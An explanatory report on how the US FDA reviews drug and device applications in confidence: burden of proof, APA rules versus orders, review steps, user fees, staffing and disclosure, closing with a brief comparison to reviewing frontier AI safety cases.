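# How the FDA approves drugs and devices in confidence, without public comment, and whether AI safety cases could be reviewed the same way

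## What premarket approval is, and why the public is not asked to comment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and high-risk medical devices in the United States. The company, called the sponsor, tests its product and sends the results to the FDA. FDA scientists examine them, and the agency then permits or refuses the sale. This is the best-known example of approval regulation, in which nobody may sell a product until the government has seen the required tests and given permission.

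The FDA reviews applications in confidence, without publishing them or routinely inviting public comment. But when it writes a general regulation, even a minor one, it normally has to publish a draft, take comments from anyone, and respond to them.

Whether a product needs approval depends on its type and risk. The sponsor of a new drug submits a new drug application (NDA), which contains the trial data, analyses, manufacturing details and proposed labelling that FDA uses to make its decision. Makers of vaccines and other biological products submit a biologics licence application, which serves the same purpose. The riskiest class of medical devices, which includes replacement heart valves, goes through premarket approval (PMA). Many other products that FDA regulates don't go through this kind of review. Companies can sell cosmetics and dietary supplements without approval, and the maker of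 a moderate-risk device usually only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### The burden of proof

Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. To get approval, the sponsor must submit full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness, along with its composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label.

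The sponsor has to show that a drug is safe and that it works. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, or if the results "do not show that such drug is safe" under the conditions on the label. It must also refuse if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, or if the sponsor lacks substantial evidence (a term with its own legal definition) that the drug works. The FDA can therefore turn a drug down because of unresolved doubt, without finding that it harms anyone. With most consumer goods, the firm sells first, and a regulator or an injured customer has to establish the danger afterwards.

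FDA built the same asymmetry into its regulations. Its statement of purpose for drug review, printed just before the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.3 Definitions* (2011), commits the agency to disapproving drugs "not shown to be safe and effective", a much larger group than drugs shown to be dangerous. FDA's hearing rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, place the burden of proof on whoever contends that a drug or device is safe or effective, whether that company is seeking approval or fighting its withdrawal.

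FDA can approve a drug as "safe" even if it causes harm, as it does with cancer drugs that poison healthy cells. The eCFR's *§ 314.50 Content and format of an NDA* requires the sponsor to explain why the drug's benefits exceed its risks under the conditions stated in the labelling. The sponsor must also report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, including trials it abandoned. Without that duty, a company could meet its burden much more easily by running many trials and submitting only the favorable ones.

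Congress built this system in stages, largely in response to disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibacterial, Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required sponsors to give FDA evidence of safety before sale, though an application took effect by default if FDA did not object in time. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, prompted the amendments of 1962. Sponsors now had to prove effectiveness as well, and FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the new test required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Congress extended premarket approval to devices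 in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive device, injured many users.

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs that had entered the market on evidence of safety alone, so their manufacturers had to show that the drugs worked. One company sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a substance from fruit, as a treatment for fragile capillaries. Outside expert panels found no proof that it worked, and FDA proposed to withdraw the approvals. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the company offered no adequate and well-controlled studies in reply. FDA withdrew the approvals and did not have to show that the products had harmed patients.

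### Rules and orders

A government could put the burden of proof on the sponsor and still publish the file for comment. The reason the public has no say is in a different statute, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how nearly all federal agencies make decisions.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) has two modes of agency decision-making, according to *Administrative Procedure Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. An agency makes law or policy for the future through rulemaking, and it decides a particular matter through adjudication, which ends in an order. Congress wanted the public to participate in rulemaking, so it required agencies to seek comment when they make rules.

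Drug approvals are legally orders, not rules. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an order as an agency's final disposition of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing". A licence includes any agency permit, certificate, approval or other form of permission. An FDA approval is therefore a licence, the decision to grant it is an order, and the months of scientific review before that decision are legally adjudication. FDA's own regulations confirm this. Under the eCFR's *§ 10.3 Definitions*, "order" includes action on a new drug application, while regulations are the agency rules that FDA publishes in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette.

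Notice and comment comes from section 553 of the APA, which covers rulemaking. According to the National Archives text, the agency publishes notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* then requires the agency to let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". Some rules are exempt, including interpretative rules and those for which the agency has good cause to skip the procedure. Section 553 does not require notice and comment when an agency issues an order.

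It makes sense to treat rules and orders differently. A rule, like legislation, binds people who had no part in making it, so they should be heard beforehand, whereas an order settles the position of a named party, and fairness to that party calls for something closer to a trial. Drug approval doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Formally, it decides one company's request for permission, but it also affects everyone who takes the drug if FDA approves it, and patients who go without it if FDA refuses, much as a rule would.

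The line between rules and orders is partly a choice Congress made. The APA's definition of a rule includes some decisions about a single firm, such as the approval of its future prices or rates. Congress could have classed drug approvals as rules too, but it chose to treat licences as orders. It would face the same choice if it created a licence for another technology.

The APA's requirements are also only a minimum. An agency may ask for comments on an order, and FDA does take them on some product decisions. For drug applications, the practical obstacle is confidentiality, because outsiders can say little of use about a file they are not allowed to read.

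### A hearing for the applicant

Instead of public comment, the drug statute gives the applicant an opportunity for a hearing. Within 180 days of filing, or longer if FDA and the applicant agree, FDA must either approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing on whether the drug is approvable. The applicant has 30 days to accept, and the hearing must begin within a further 90 days unless both sides agree otherwise.

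Under its regulations, before formally refusing an application, FDA sends the sponsor a complete response letter (CRL) explaining why it cannot approve the application in its present form. FDA then formally refuses the application only if the sponsor asks for a hearing and the agency finds grounds for refusal, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 314.125*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. Sponsors usually prefer to fix the application or drop it. A sponsor that contests the decision and loses can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the court must accept FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

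Congress gave the public no equivalent to any of this. Under section 355, only "the applicant" can appeal, and only against an order refusing or withdrawing approval. A patient group that thinks FDA has approved a dangerous drug has to challenge the approval some other way.

Outsiders can take part only if FDA holds a hearing on an application, which happens only when FDA plans to refuse it and the sponsor objects. If FDA grants a hearing, it publishes a notice, and anyone may apply within 30 days to participate. Under the hearing rules, participants who are not parties can submit written testimony and evidence and present oral argument, but they ordinarily cannot cross-examine witnesses. Most of the record goes on public display. FDA also notifies other manufacturers of identical, related or similar drugs, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) provides. When FDA plans to approve a product,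 the sponsor has nothing to contest and there is no hearing, so people worried that the product is unsafe cannot take part when their objections would matter most.

### One regulation and one approval

Following a decision of each type from start to finish shows the difference most clearly. In the early 1980s, the FDA began rewriting its regulations on drug applications, and it issued the final version in February 1985. The eCFR's *§ 10.40 Promulgation of regulations for the efficient enforcement of the law* sets out the procedure the agency now follows when it writes regulations.

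FDA first publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, with its reasons and references to all the information it relies on. Anyone may then comment, normally for 60 days and never for fewer than 10. Staff date and number the comments and place them in a public file called a docket. The Commissioner, who heads FDA, must decide solely on that record, and how persuasive the comments are ordinarily matters more than how many there are. If FDA goes ahead, it publishes the final regulation with a preamble that summarises each type of comment and gives the agency's conclusion on it. The regulation normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and anyone who still objects can petition for reconsideration.

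The preamble to the 1985 rules, reproduced in *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, has well over a hundred numbered entries, including replies to public comments. One commenter feared that a new waiver provision would let companies sell drugs without adequate clinical data. FDA replied that it had no power to waive statutory requirements. Another complained that FDA treated too much safety and effectiveness data as confidential, and suggested that sponsors index the records they wanted to keep secret, so that anyone requesting a record could see and challenge the sponsor's reasons. FDA refused, arguing that sponsors would have to index great numbers of records whose status nobody would ever dispute, and that its own staff already had a heavy load of information requests. So the public did get to comment on the secrecy of drug applications in general, and FDA published its reasons for rejecting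 the criticism.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new heart drug. Its dealings with FDA probably began years before the application. By statute, FDA must meet with a sponsor that makes a reasonable written request to agree on the design and size of its main trials, and it gives the sponsor the minutes on request. When the trials are finished, the company files its NDA. FDA publishes no proposal and opens no docket for comments. During the review, the company sends safety updates, the first four months after filing. At the end, FDA writes to the company with its decision.

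A cardiologist with doubts about the drug could write to FDA during those months, and the agency may consider any information it has. But she would not have seen the trial data, and FDA would not have to reply unless she filed a citizen petition, a formal request that requires a response. FDA publishes much of its reasoning after an approval, when patients may already be taking the drug. Because FDA did not ask for outside objections, it does not have to answer them in what it publishes.

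The contrast comes partly from what commenters need to see, which has little to do with the APA. Critics of the 1985 rules needed only the proposed text, which anyone could read. To comment usefully on the heart drug, people would need the trial results and probably the analyses behind them. Without these, they would mostly offer opinions about the company. But the sponsor paid for the results and analyses and does not want its competitors to see them.

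### Frontier AI models and safety cases

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. A single model may write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, so its developer cannot list every use in advance.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Its author divides an overall claim into narrower claims and supports each with tests, analysis or operating experience. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long prepared safety cases for their regulators.

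People ask whether a regulator could review an AI safety case like a drug file because the two situations are similar. An AI developer, like a drug sponsor, knows its product best, runs most of the tests and profits from approval. Much of what a reviewer would need to see is commercially valuable, and some of it, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, could do harm if published. In a new drug application, the sponsor has to argue that the drug's benefits exceed its risks under the conditions on the label, and in a safety case the developer similarly argues that the system is acceptably safe under conditions the developer must spell out.

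"FDA for AI" can refer to the burden of proof, under which a developer could not release a model until it had shown the model to be acceptably safe, or to the closed procedure, in which government staff judge the evidence without public comment. The FDA combines the two, but they come from different statutes, and a legislature could adopt the burden of proof without the closed procedure.

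## How FDA reviews an application inside the agency

A sponsor that wants to try a new compound in people first files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains animal safety studies, manufacturing details, and the plan for the first trial. The sponsor may begin the trial 30 days after FDA receives the IND unless FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order not to start. Unlike a sale, the trial does not need FDA's explicit approval.

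Trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of people to learn which doses they tolerate and how their bodies process it. In phase 2, researchers look for signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 trials, often with hundreds or thousands of patients, provide most of the evidence that the drug works.

The meeting at the end of phase 2 is often the most important of the sponsor's meetings with FDA about its trials, because the sponsor can still change the trials on which its application will depend. They discuss what to measure, what to compare the drug with, how many patients to enrol and how to treat missing data. They try to settle these questions before anyone has seen the results, because a sponsor that chose its measure afterwards could pick the one on which its drug did best. However, FDA does not always keep to its advice. Several biotechnology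 companies reported that FDA had reversed its earlier guidance during the leadership turmoil of 2025 and early 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*.

Before applying, the sponsor usually meets FDA once more to agree on what a complete application will contain. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the commitments that govern review times until September 2027, recommends holding this meeting at least two months before submission. The sponsor may arrange to send minor items, such as updated stability data, up to 30 days after the application, but not the full report of a phase 3 trial.

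### Filing, review and inspection

FDA takes 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If the application isn't, FDA can refuse to file it. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's biologics centre, refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, but the agency quickly reversed the decision after wide criticism (BioSpace, *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026*, 2026). A sponsor can still insist on a review after a refusal, but FDA will then generally ignore its amendments and ask it no questions.

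Once FDA files the application, specialists divide it among themselves:

- Medical reviewers, who are mostly physicians, judge whether the drug's effect matters to patients and examine the deaths and serious side effects.
- Statisticians check whether the design and analysis of the trials support the claimed effect.
- Toxicologists read the animal studies for signs of cancer, birth defects or organ damage, which human trials may be too short or too small to reveal.
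- Clinical pharmacologists study how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and whether some patients need a different dose.
- Manufacturing reviewers check the drug's composition, purity and stability, and whether the factory can reliably make the same product that the patients in the trials took.

For a drug against infections, microbiologists also examine how it acts on the microbe and how resistance might develop. Each specialist writes a primary review, a more senior colleague reviews that work, and a team leader combines the findings from all the disciplines for the official who signs the decision.

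FDA checks more than the written application. The eCFR's content rules require the sponsor to supply samples on request, enough for FDA's laboratories to run each test in the application three times. Investigators may visit the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' records with the data in the application. They also inspect factories and list the problems they find on Form 483.

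FDA can reject a drug because of manufacturing problems alone. Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that in August 2026 the agency turned down ITM Isotope Technologies' treatment for neuroendocrine tumours because of manufacturing issues, although it had no clinical or safety concerns.

### Rerunning the sponsor's analysis

FDA receives data on individual patients as well as the sponsor's summaries. The Code of Federal Regulations requires data on each patient in every adequate and well-controlled study and in the earliest human studies, along with safety data from the other trials. The sponsor must also submit the case report form, which is the trial's record of a single patient, for everyone who died during a study or left because of an adverse event. This includes patients who took a placebo, and it applies whether or not anyone thought the drug was responsible.

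With these data, FDA statisticians can repeat the sponsor's calculations and then change the assumptions. Suppose a sponsor randomly assigns 200 patients to its drug and 200 to a placebo. Fifty people stop taking the drug early, and ten stop taking the placebo. The sponsor analyses only those who finished. Of these, 90 of 150 improved on the drug (60 percent), compared with 86 of 190 on the placebo (about 45 percent). The drug seems to help an extra 15 patients in every 100.

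An FDA statistician then counts everyone who stopped treatment early as not having improved. By this count, 90 of 200 patients (45 percent) improved on the drug and 86 of 200 (43 percent) improved on the placebo. The sponsor's arithmetic was correct, but most of the apparent benefit came from leaving out the patients who stopped early. A reader who saw only the published percentages could not have known this.

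FDA statisticians can also check whether a single hospital accounts for most of the effect, whether the sponsor departed from its planned analysis, and whether a rare harm appears when they combine several trials. Medical reviewers can read the case report forms and disagree with the sponsor about what caused a death. If they need more data, the head of the review division can ask for it, and FDA may extend the review if the sponsor takes longer than 30 days to answer.

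Other regulators have reviewed applications with less data than the FDA uses. The European Medicines Agency traditionally relied on companies' own analyses and began a pilot with patient-level data only in 2022.

Reanalysis cannot repair data that trial staff recorded badly or never recorded, which is one reason FDA inspects trial sites. FDA's statisticians can also make mistakes. During the review, the sponsor is usually the only outside party that knows the data well. It has good reason to point out errors that hurt its drug, but little reason to point out those that help it.

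### Substantial evidence, and benefit against risk

The reviewers apply a legal test of substantial evidence. Section 355 defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label.

Under FDA's regulations, an adequate and well-controlled study needs a clear objective, a valid comparison, groups of patients who are alike at the start, precautions against bias, a reliable measure of the result and a sound analysis. Random assignment usually makes the groups alike, and blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug, reduces bias. The comparison can be with a placebo, another dose, an existing treatment or no treatment. If doctors know the course of a disease well, the comparison can sometimes be with past patients. A doctor's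 account of patients who got better cannot meet this standard by itself, no matter how many patients it covers.

FDA has traditionally looked for two trials showing that a drug works, because one good result can be luck. Under the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two independent trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, which helps when a disease is too rare for two large trials. For serious diseases, FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as tumour shrinkage, and require the sponsor to confirm the benefit later.

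A drug that works may still do too much harm, so FDA's reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, what harm it does and whether doctors can manage that harm. A drug that badly damages the liver of one patient in 1,000 might be acceptable for pancreatic cancer but not for hay fever. Reviewers have no formula for combining these factors, so they can agree on the data and still disagree about whether to approve the drug.

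### The review clock

Reviewers work more to the user-fee goals, which FDA negotiates with industry in return for the fees companies pay, than to the statute's 180 days. For a new molecular entity (a drug whose active ingredient FDA has never approved), FDA aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months of the end of the 60-day filing period. The goal is 6 months for priority applications, which are for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. If FDA has already approved the active ingredient in another product, the 10 or 6 months run from the day the application arrives.

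Suppose a sponsor submits an application for a new molecular entity on 11 March 2027. Under FDA's current goals, the dates would be these:

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Last date for the recommended pre-submission meeting | 11 January 2027 | 11 January 2027 |
| Sponsor submits the application | 11 March 2027 | 11 March 2027 |
| Last date for agreed late items | 10 April 2027 | 10 April 2027 |
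| Filing period ends and the clock starts | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2027 |
| Last date for FDA's letter on early concerns | 24 May 2027 | 24 May 2027 |
| Last date for the late-cycle meeting, if no advisory committee meets | 10 December 2027 | 10 September 2027 |
| Last date for an advisory committee, if FDA calls one | 10 January 2028 | 29 September 2027 |
| Goal date for the decision | 10 March 2028 | 10 November 2027 |
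| Goal date after one extension | 10 June 2028 | 10 February 2028 |

FDA tells the sponsor about problems as the review proceeds, so the sponsor can respond months before the decision. In the letter due by 24 May, FDA identifies problems it noticed while deciding whether to file the application. FDA staff meet internally around the middle of the review and generally telephone the sponsor within two weeks to describe any significant issues and major safety concerns. Before the late-cycle meeting, they send the sponsor a memorandum on the remaining deficiencies.

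If the sponsor sends a major new study or reanalysis, FDA may add three months, but only once in each round of review. Except in rare circumstances, it is supposed to do so only when the new material could lead to approval in that round. If FDA misses a goal date, the drug is not automatically approved. FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications and other submissions received in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Preliminary figures for fiscal year 2025 show that it met eight.

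Towards the end of the review, FDA and the sponsor negotiate the labelling. The sponsor has already annotated its proposed text to show which evidence supports each statement. FDA may insist on a narrower group of patients, a different dose or a stronger warning. It may also require further studies after approval, or special controls on how doctors and pharmacies handle the drug.

FDA then approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which it long kept confidential. In the first round of review, FDA approved 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024, by its own preliminary count. If the sponsor fixes the problems and resubmits, FDA aims to decide within two months for minor changes and six for larger ones.

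### Devices under premarket approval

FDA reviews high-risk devices in a similar way. Before testing a device in people, the sponsor generally needs an investigational device exemption, and FDA has 30 days to object to the request. The later PMA application contains laboratory tests, clinical results, manufacturing details and proposed labelling. Engineers play a larger part than in drug reviews because devices can fail mechanically, as when a heart valve's metal cracks or its leaflets wear out.

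The sponsor must give FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. For safety, the probable benefits must outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as directed. For effectiveness, the device must produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

FDA judges devices on "valid scientific evidence", a wider category than the evidence it accepts for drugs. It includes well-controlled trials, but also partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and significant experience with a marketed device. The difference is partly practical, since a surgeon cannot easily give a patient a placebo heart valve, and engineers may improve a device several times during a long trial.

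FDA has 45 days to decide whether to file a premarket approval application (PMA), which means accepting it for full review. By statute, it must decide on the PMA within 180 days of receiving it, unless FDA and the sponsor agree to more time. If the sponsor asks, FDA must meet with them within 100 days of receipt to discuss the state of the review.

FDA may send the application to a device panel, a committee of outside experts. It must do so if the sponsor asks, unless the application largely repeats information that a panel has already reviewed. The panel makes a recommendation, which FDA can reject. FDA's user-fee goals allow 180 days without a panel and 320 with one, not counting time FDA spends waiting for the sponsor to answer questions. If the sponsor in the example took 90 days to answer, the goal date without a panel would move from 7 September to 6 December.

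FDA ends a successful review with an approval order, which may require the sponsor to keep studying the device after sales begin. If the evidence falls short, FDA writes to the sponsor to explain what is missing, and it can issue an order denying approval.

| | New drug | High-risk device |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Investigational new drug application | Investigational device exemption |
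| Legal test | Safe, with substantial evidence of effectiveness | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Acceptable evidence | Adequate and well-controlled investigations | Valid scientific evidence, including some weaker designs |
| Statutory clock | 180 days, or longer by agreement | 180 days, or longer by agreement |
| User-fee goal | 10 or 6 months, after a 60-day filing period for new ingredients | 180 days, or 320 with a panel |
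| Favourable decision | Approval letter | Approval order |

Moderate-risk devices on the lighter, substantial-equivalence route often need no clinical trial. FDA can move a type of device from the strictest class to a lower one. Craven reported that FDA proposed this in August 2026 for digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional breast imaging, because it believed special controls could provide the necessary assurance.

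### Who pays and who does the work

Taxpayers funded FDA's drug reviews until 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). The act lets FDA charge the companies whose products it reviews. A company pays a fee when it submits an application, recently more than $4 million if the application contains clinical data. It also pays annual fees for its products on the market. These fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs.

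Critics object that FDA depends on money from the industry it regulates and negotiates with that industry over how it will work. The sponsor owes the application fee whatever FDA decides, so FDA does not earn more by approving a drug. But the agreement they negotiate may affect FDA's priorities, because the review goals measure whether FDA acts on time, not whether its decisions are right.

Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027. In August 2026 FDA published the commitments it proposes for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Unlike the applications, these commitments were open to public comment until 16 October. FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

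The proposal keeps the 10-month and 6-month goals, according to Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). Most of the changes to the review itself are meant to prevent avoidable refusals. Sponsors could mark the plans for their most important trials so that FDA answers critical questions about them before the trials start. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes new meetings about factories before a sponsor applies and after an inspection. FDA would also try to warn a sponsor when an inspector's findings might lead to a refusal, and it could extend the goal date once, by three months, while the sponsor responded. Mondaq's *Root Causes* adds that FDA would give at least 60 days' notice of an inspection tied to an original application. The notice would help ensure the factory is making the drug when inspectors come, but it would also give the company time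 to tidy up.

An outside contractor would study first-round reviews and recommend ways to reduce refusals, missed goals and extensions. The proposed fee changes also have economic aims. A sponsor would pay half the application fee if its application included data from at least one phase 1 trial conducted in the United States and started after 1 October 2027. Only companies based in the United States would qualify for the small-business waiver.

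FDA also has to find enough reviewers. In fiscal year 2025, its drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees and its biologics centre a net 224, according to *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025). Both had grown the year before. FDA said it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025, according to the headline of Gingery (2026), *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*. Some employees were laid off, and others took early retirement, including many managers with decades of experience. One observer quoted by PharmaVoice said that such people know how to handle an application unlike earlier ones.

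By June 2026 FDA wanted to hire about 2,200 people across the agency, and roughly 600 were joining, according to BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts*. In November it still had more than 1,000 vacancies, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The proposed fee agreement would reserve money to restore drug-review staffing to about its fiscal year 2025 level. It would also reduce the programme's base revenue by about $48.3 million, mostly through administrative savings.

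The senior posts have been unstable too. At least ten people led the drug and biologics centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026, when Commissioner Marty Makary left. In November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that Brenner, a former senior FDA official, would lead the agency for the time being.

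The FDA has kept up its output better than these staff losses might suggest. BioSpace counted 79 FDA decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, while novel approvals rose from 19 to 26. But applications take most of a year to review, so the full effect of losing staff may take time to appear. Counts of decisions are also weak evidence of how closely reviewers read the files.

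### The National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 Makary launched a pilot programme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, under which FDA promised to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of about 10 to 12. Sponsors had to submit the manufacturing section and draft labelling at least 60 days before the rest of the application. Physicians and scientists from different disciplines would read the material in advance and then meet for a day, much as hospital specialists meet to decide how to treat a cancer patient.

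Under FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a senior committee would evaluate applications instead of the usual discipline teams. FDA said its standards for safety and effectiveness would stay the same. According to Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?*, the directors of FDA's centres and certain senior advisers could vote on approval, and the Commissioner chaired the committee without a vote.

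Companies could qualify for a faster review by addressing a public health crisis or a large unmet medical need. They could also qualify by moving manufacturing to the United States or lowering their American prices, neither of which bears on whether a drug is safe or works.

FDA did not invite public comment on the pilot until June 2026, about a year after it began. Drug companies, physicians and patient advocates asked the agency to explain more clearly how it chose and reviewed drugs, as BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reported. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, wanted FDA to end the pilot because he thought a few executives should not be able to override the centres' established process.

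That month, a dispute over FDA's review of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield became public. Sanofi had reportedly asked FDA to revoke the drug's voucher after interference by Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre. Her successor, Michael Davis, confirmed the interference in a memorandum, according to BioSpace.

*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that FDA had "quietly shelved" the pilot by November. Anonymous sources told Reuters that companies could still apply, but their applications made no progress. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed that account and reported that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval. The council had become inactive and had not vetted the two most recent approvals. FDA told BioSpace that work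 under the pilot was continuing and that career staff were still reviewing drugs that already held vouchers.

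## What FDA keeps secret, what it publishes, and when

FDA knows far more about a drug than prescribing doctors can find out. What FDA makes public depends on the kind of record and the stage the product has reached. It discloses little before approval and much more afterwards, but it usually withholds full trial data for years and may never release manufacturing details.

The secrecy begins with human testing. FDA will not confirm that an investigational new drug application exists unless its existence is already public, under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND*. A patient in the trial can ask for any safety report about their own use of the drug, but not for the rest of the file. The eCFR's *Confidentiality of data and information* sets similar rules for devices in testing.

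*21 CFR Part 314* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for the later application to sell the drug. FDA will not reveal that the application exists until it sends an approval letter, again unless its existence is already public. Even if it is, FDA keeps the contents confidential during the review, although the Commissioner may release a summary of selected data for public discussion of a pending issue, such as at an advisory committee meeting.

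These rules bind FDA but not the sponsor, and companies often announce their applications to investors, along with whichever results they choose to mention. They must also register most trials after phase 1 on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and post summary results there. Outsiders therefore often know that a drug is under review and what its maker says about it, but they cannot check those statements against the file.

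For a new drug, the position at each stage is roughly this:

| Record | Testing | Under review | Approved | Refused or abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the application | Secret unless already public | Secret unless already public | Public | Secret unless already public |
| Trial protocols | Secret | Secret | Available unless they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information | Available on request in principle |
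| Summaries of safety and effectiveness | Secret | Secret, except for selected data on a pending issue | Public | Available on request in principle |
| Full trial reports and patient-level data | Secret | Secret | Usually withheld until FDA could approve a generic version | Available on request in principle, without patients' identities |
| Manufacturing details | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret, unless the product is abandoned and the details have lost their commercial value |
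| Reviewers' memos | Secret | Secret | Published with redactions | Usually withheld |

Outsiders may get less data in practice than the last column suggests. The full data become available if nobody is working to get the application approved, or if FDA has finally refused it and the sponsor has no appeals left. But FDA rarely reaches a final refusal. A sponsor that has dropped its application may still hope to revive the drug or sell it to another company, and it can ask FDA to withhold the data because of "extraordinary circumstances". If the application's existence never became public, outsiders may not know there is anything to request. FDA began publishing some of its complete response letters in 2025, but publishing these letters does not release the trial data.

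FDA used to disclose some applications before approving them. In the 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an application* allowed FDA to disclose an application once it had sent the sponsor an "approvable letter", which meant the application could be approved if the sponsor met certain conditions. FDA kept a public list of these applications. It later replaced approvable letters with complete response letters and delayed disclosure until approval.

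### Vaccines and devices

Before approval, FDA keeps vaccines and other biological products just as secret, under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 601.51*, 2012). Once a product is approved, the public can immediately request all its safety and effectiveness data, unless there are extraordinary circumstances. The public therefore has a much stronger legal claim to the full trial data on a newly approved vaccine than on a newly approved pill.

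The difference reflects concerns about competition and has little to do with what patients or doctors need to know. When FDA wrote these rules, a company could not get a biological product licensed by relying on a rival's trials, so disclosure seemed less likely to hurt the company that had paid for the trials. Congress changed that in 2010 by creating a shorter route for near-copies of biological products.

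The eCFR's *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file* requires FDA to publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its decision to approve or deny an application for a high-risk device. The summary describes the device, the tests and the clinical results, and explains FDA's decision. The rules therefore make a denial more public for a device than for a drug. FDA can also treat a device application as abandoned if the sponsor ignores a request for information for 180 days and then fails to respond within 7 days of a further notice. The safety and effectiveness data then become available to the public, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

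### The action package

Congress amended section 355 in 2007 to require FDA to publish an action package after it approves a drug. The package contains the reviewers' memos and related records. FDA must post it within 30 days of approval if the drug has a new active ingredient, and otherwise within 30 days of receiving a third request for the records. FDA must generally post a summary review, which covers the conclusions of all the disciplines, within 48 hours of approval.

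The summary review must describe disagreements among reviewers, and between reviewers and the sponsor, and explain how FDA resolved them. Managers may not alter a reviewer's scientific review once it is final. The regulations still describe an older document, the Summary Basis of Approval, which the sponsor could draft and FDA could then revise. Reviewers' memos are much more useful to a sceptical reader than a summary first drafted by the sponsor.

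If FDA approved the imaginary drug from the earlier timetable on its standard goal date, 10 March 2028, it would have to publish the action package by 9 April. An outside statistician could then read how FDA had recalculated the trial results but could not repeat the calculation, because the package does not contain individual patients' data.

Those data generally stay confidential until FDA could approve a generic copy. By law, that takes about five years for a drug with a new active ingredient, and often longer because of patents. Congress set this timing in 1984 while FDA was still working on its own proposal, and FDA acknowledged in the preamble to its 1985 rules that the proposal had become moot. Doctors may have been prescribing the drug for a decade by the time outsiders can request the data.

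### Trade secrets and the Freedom of Information Act

FDA's disclosure rules rest on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which since 1967 has let anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential.

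FDA defines a trade secret narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. The recipe for a tablet coating might qualify, but trial results usually don't, because they describe the drug's effects on patients rather than how to make it. Trial results can still be confidential commercial information, a wider category that covers valuable business information its owner keeps private.

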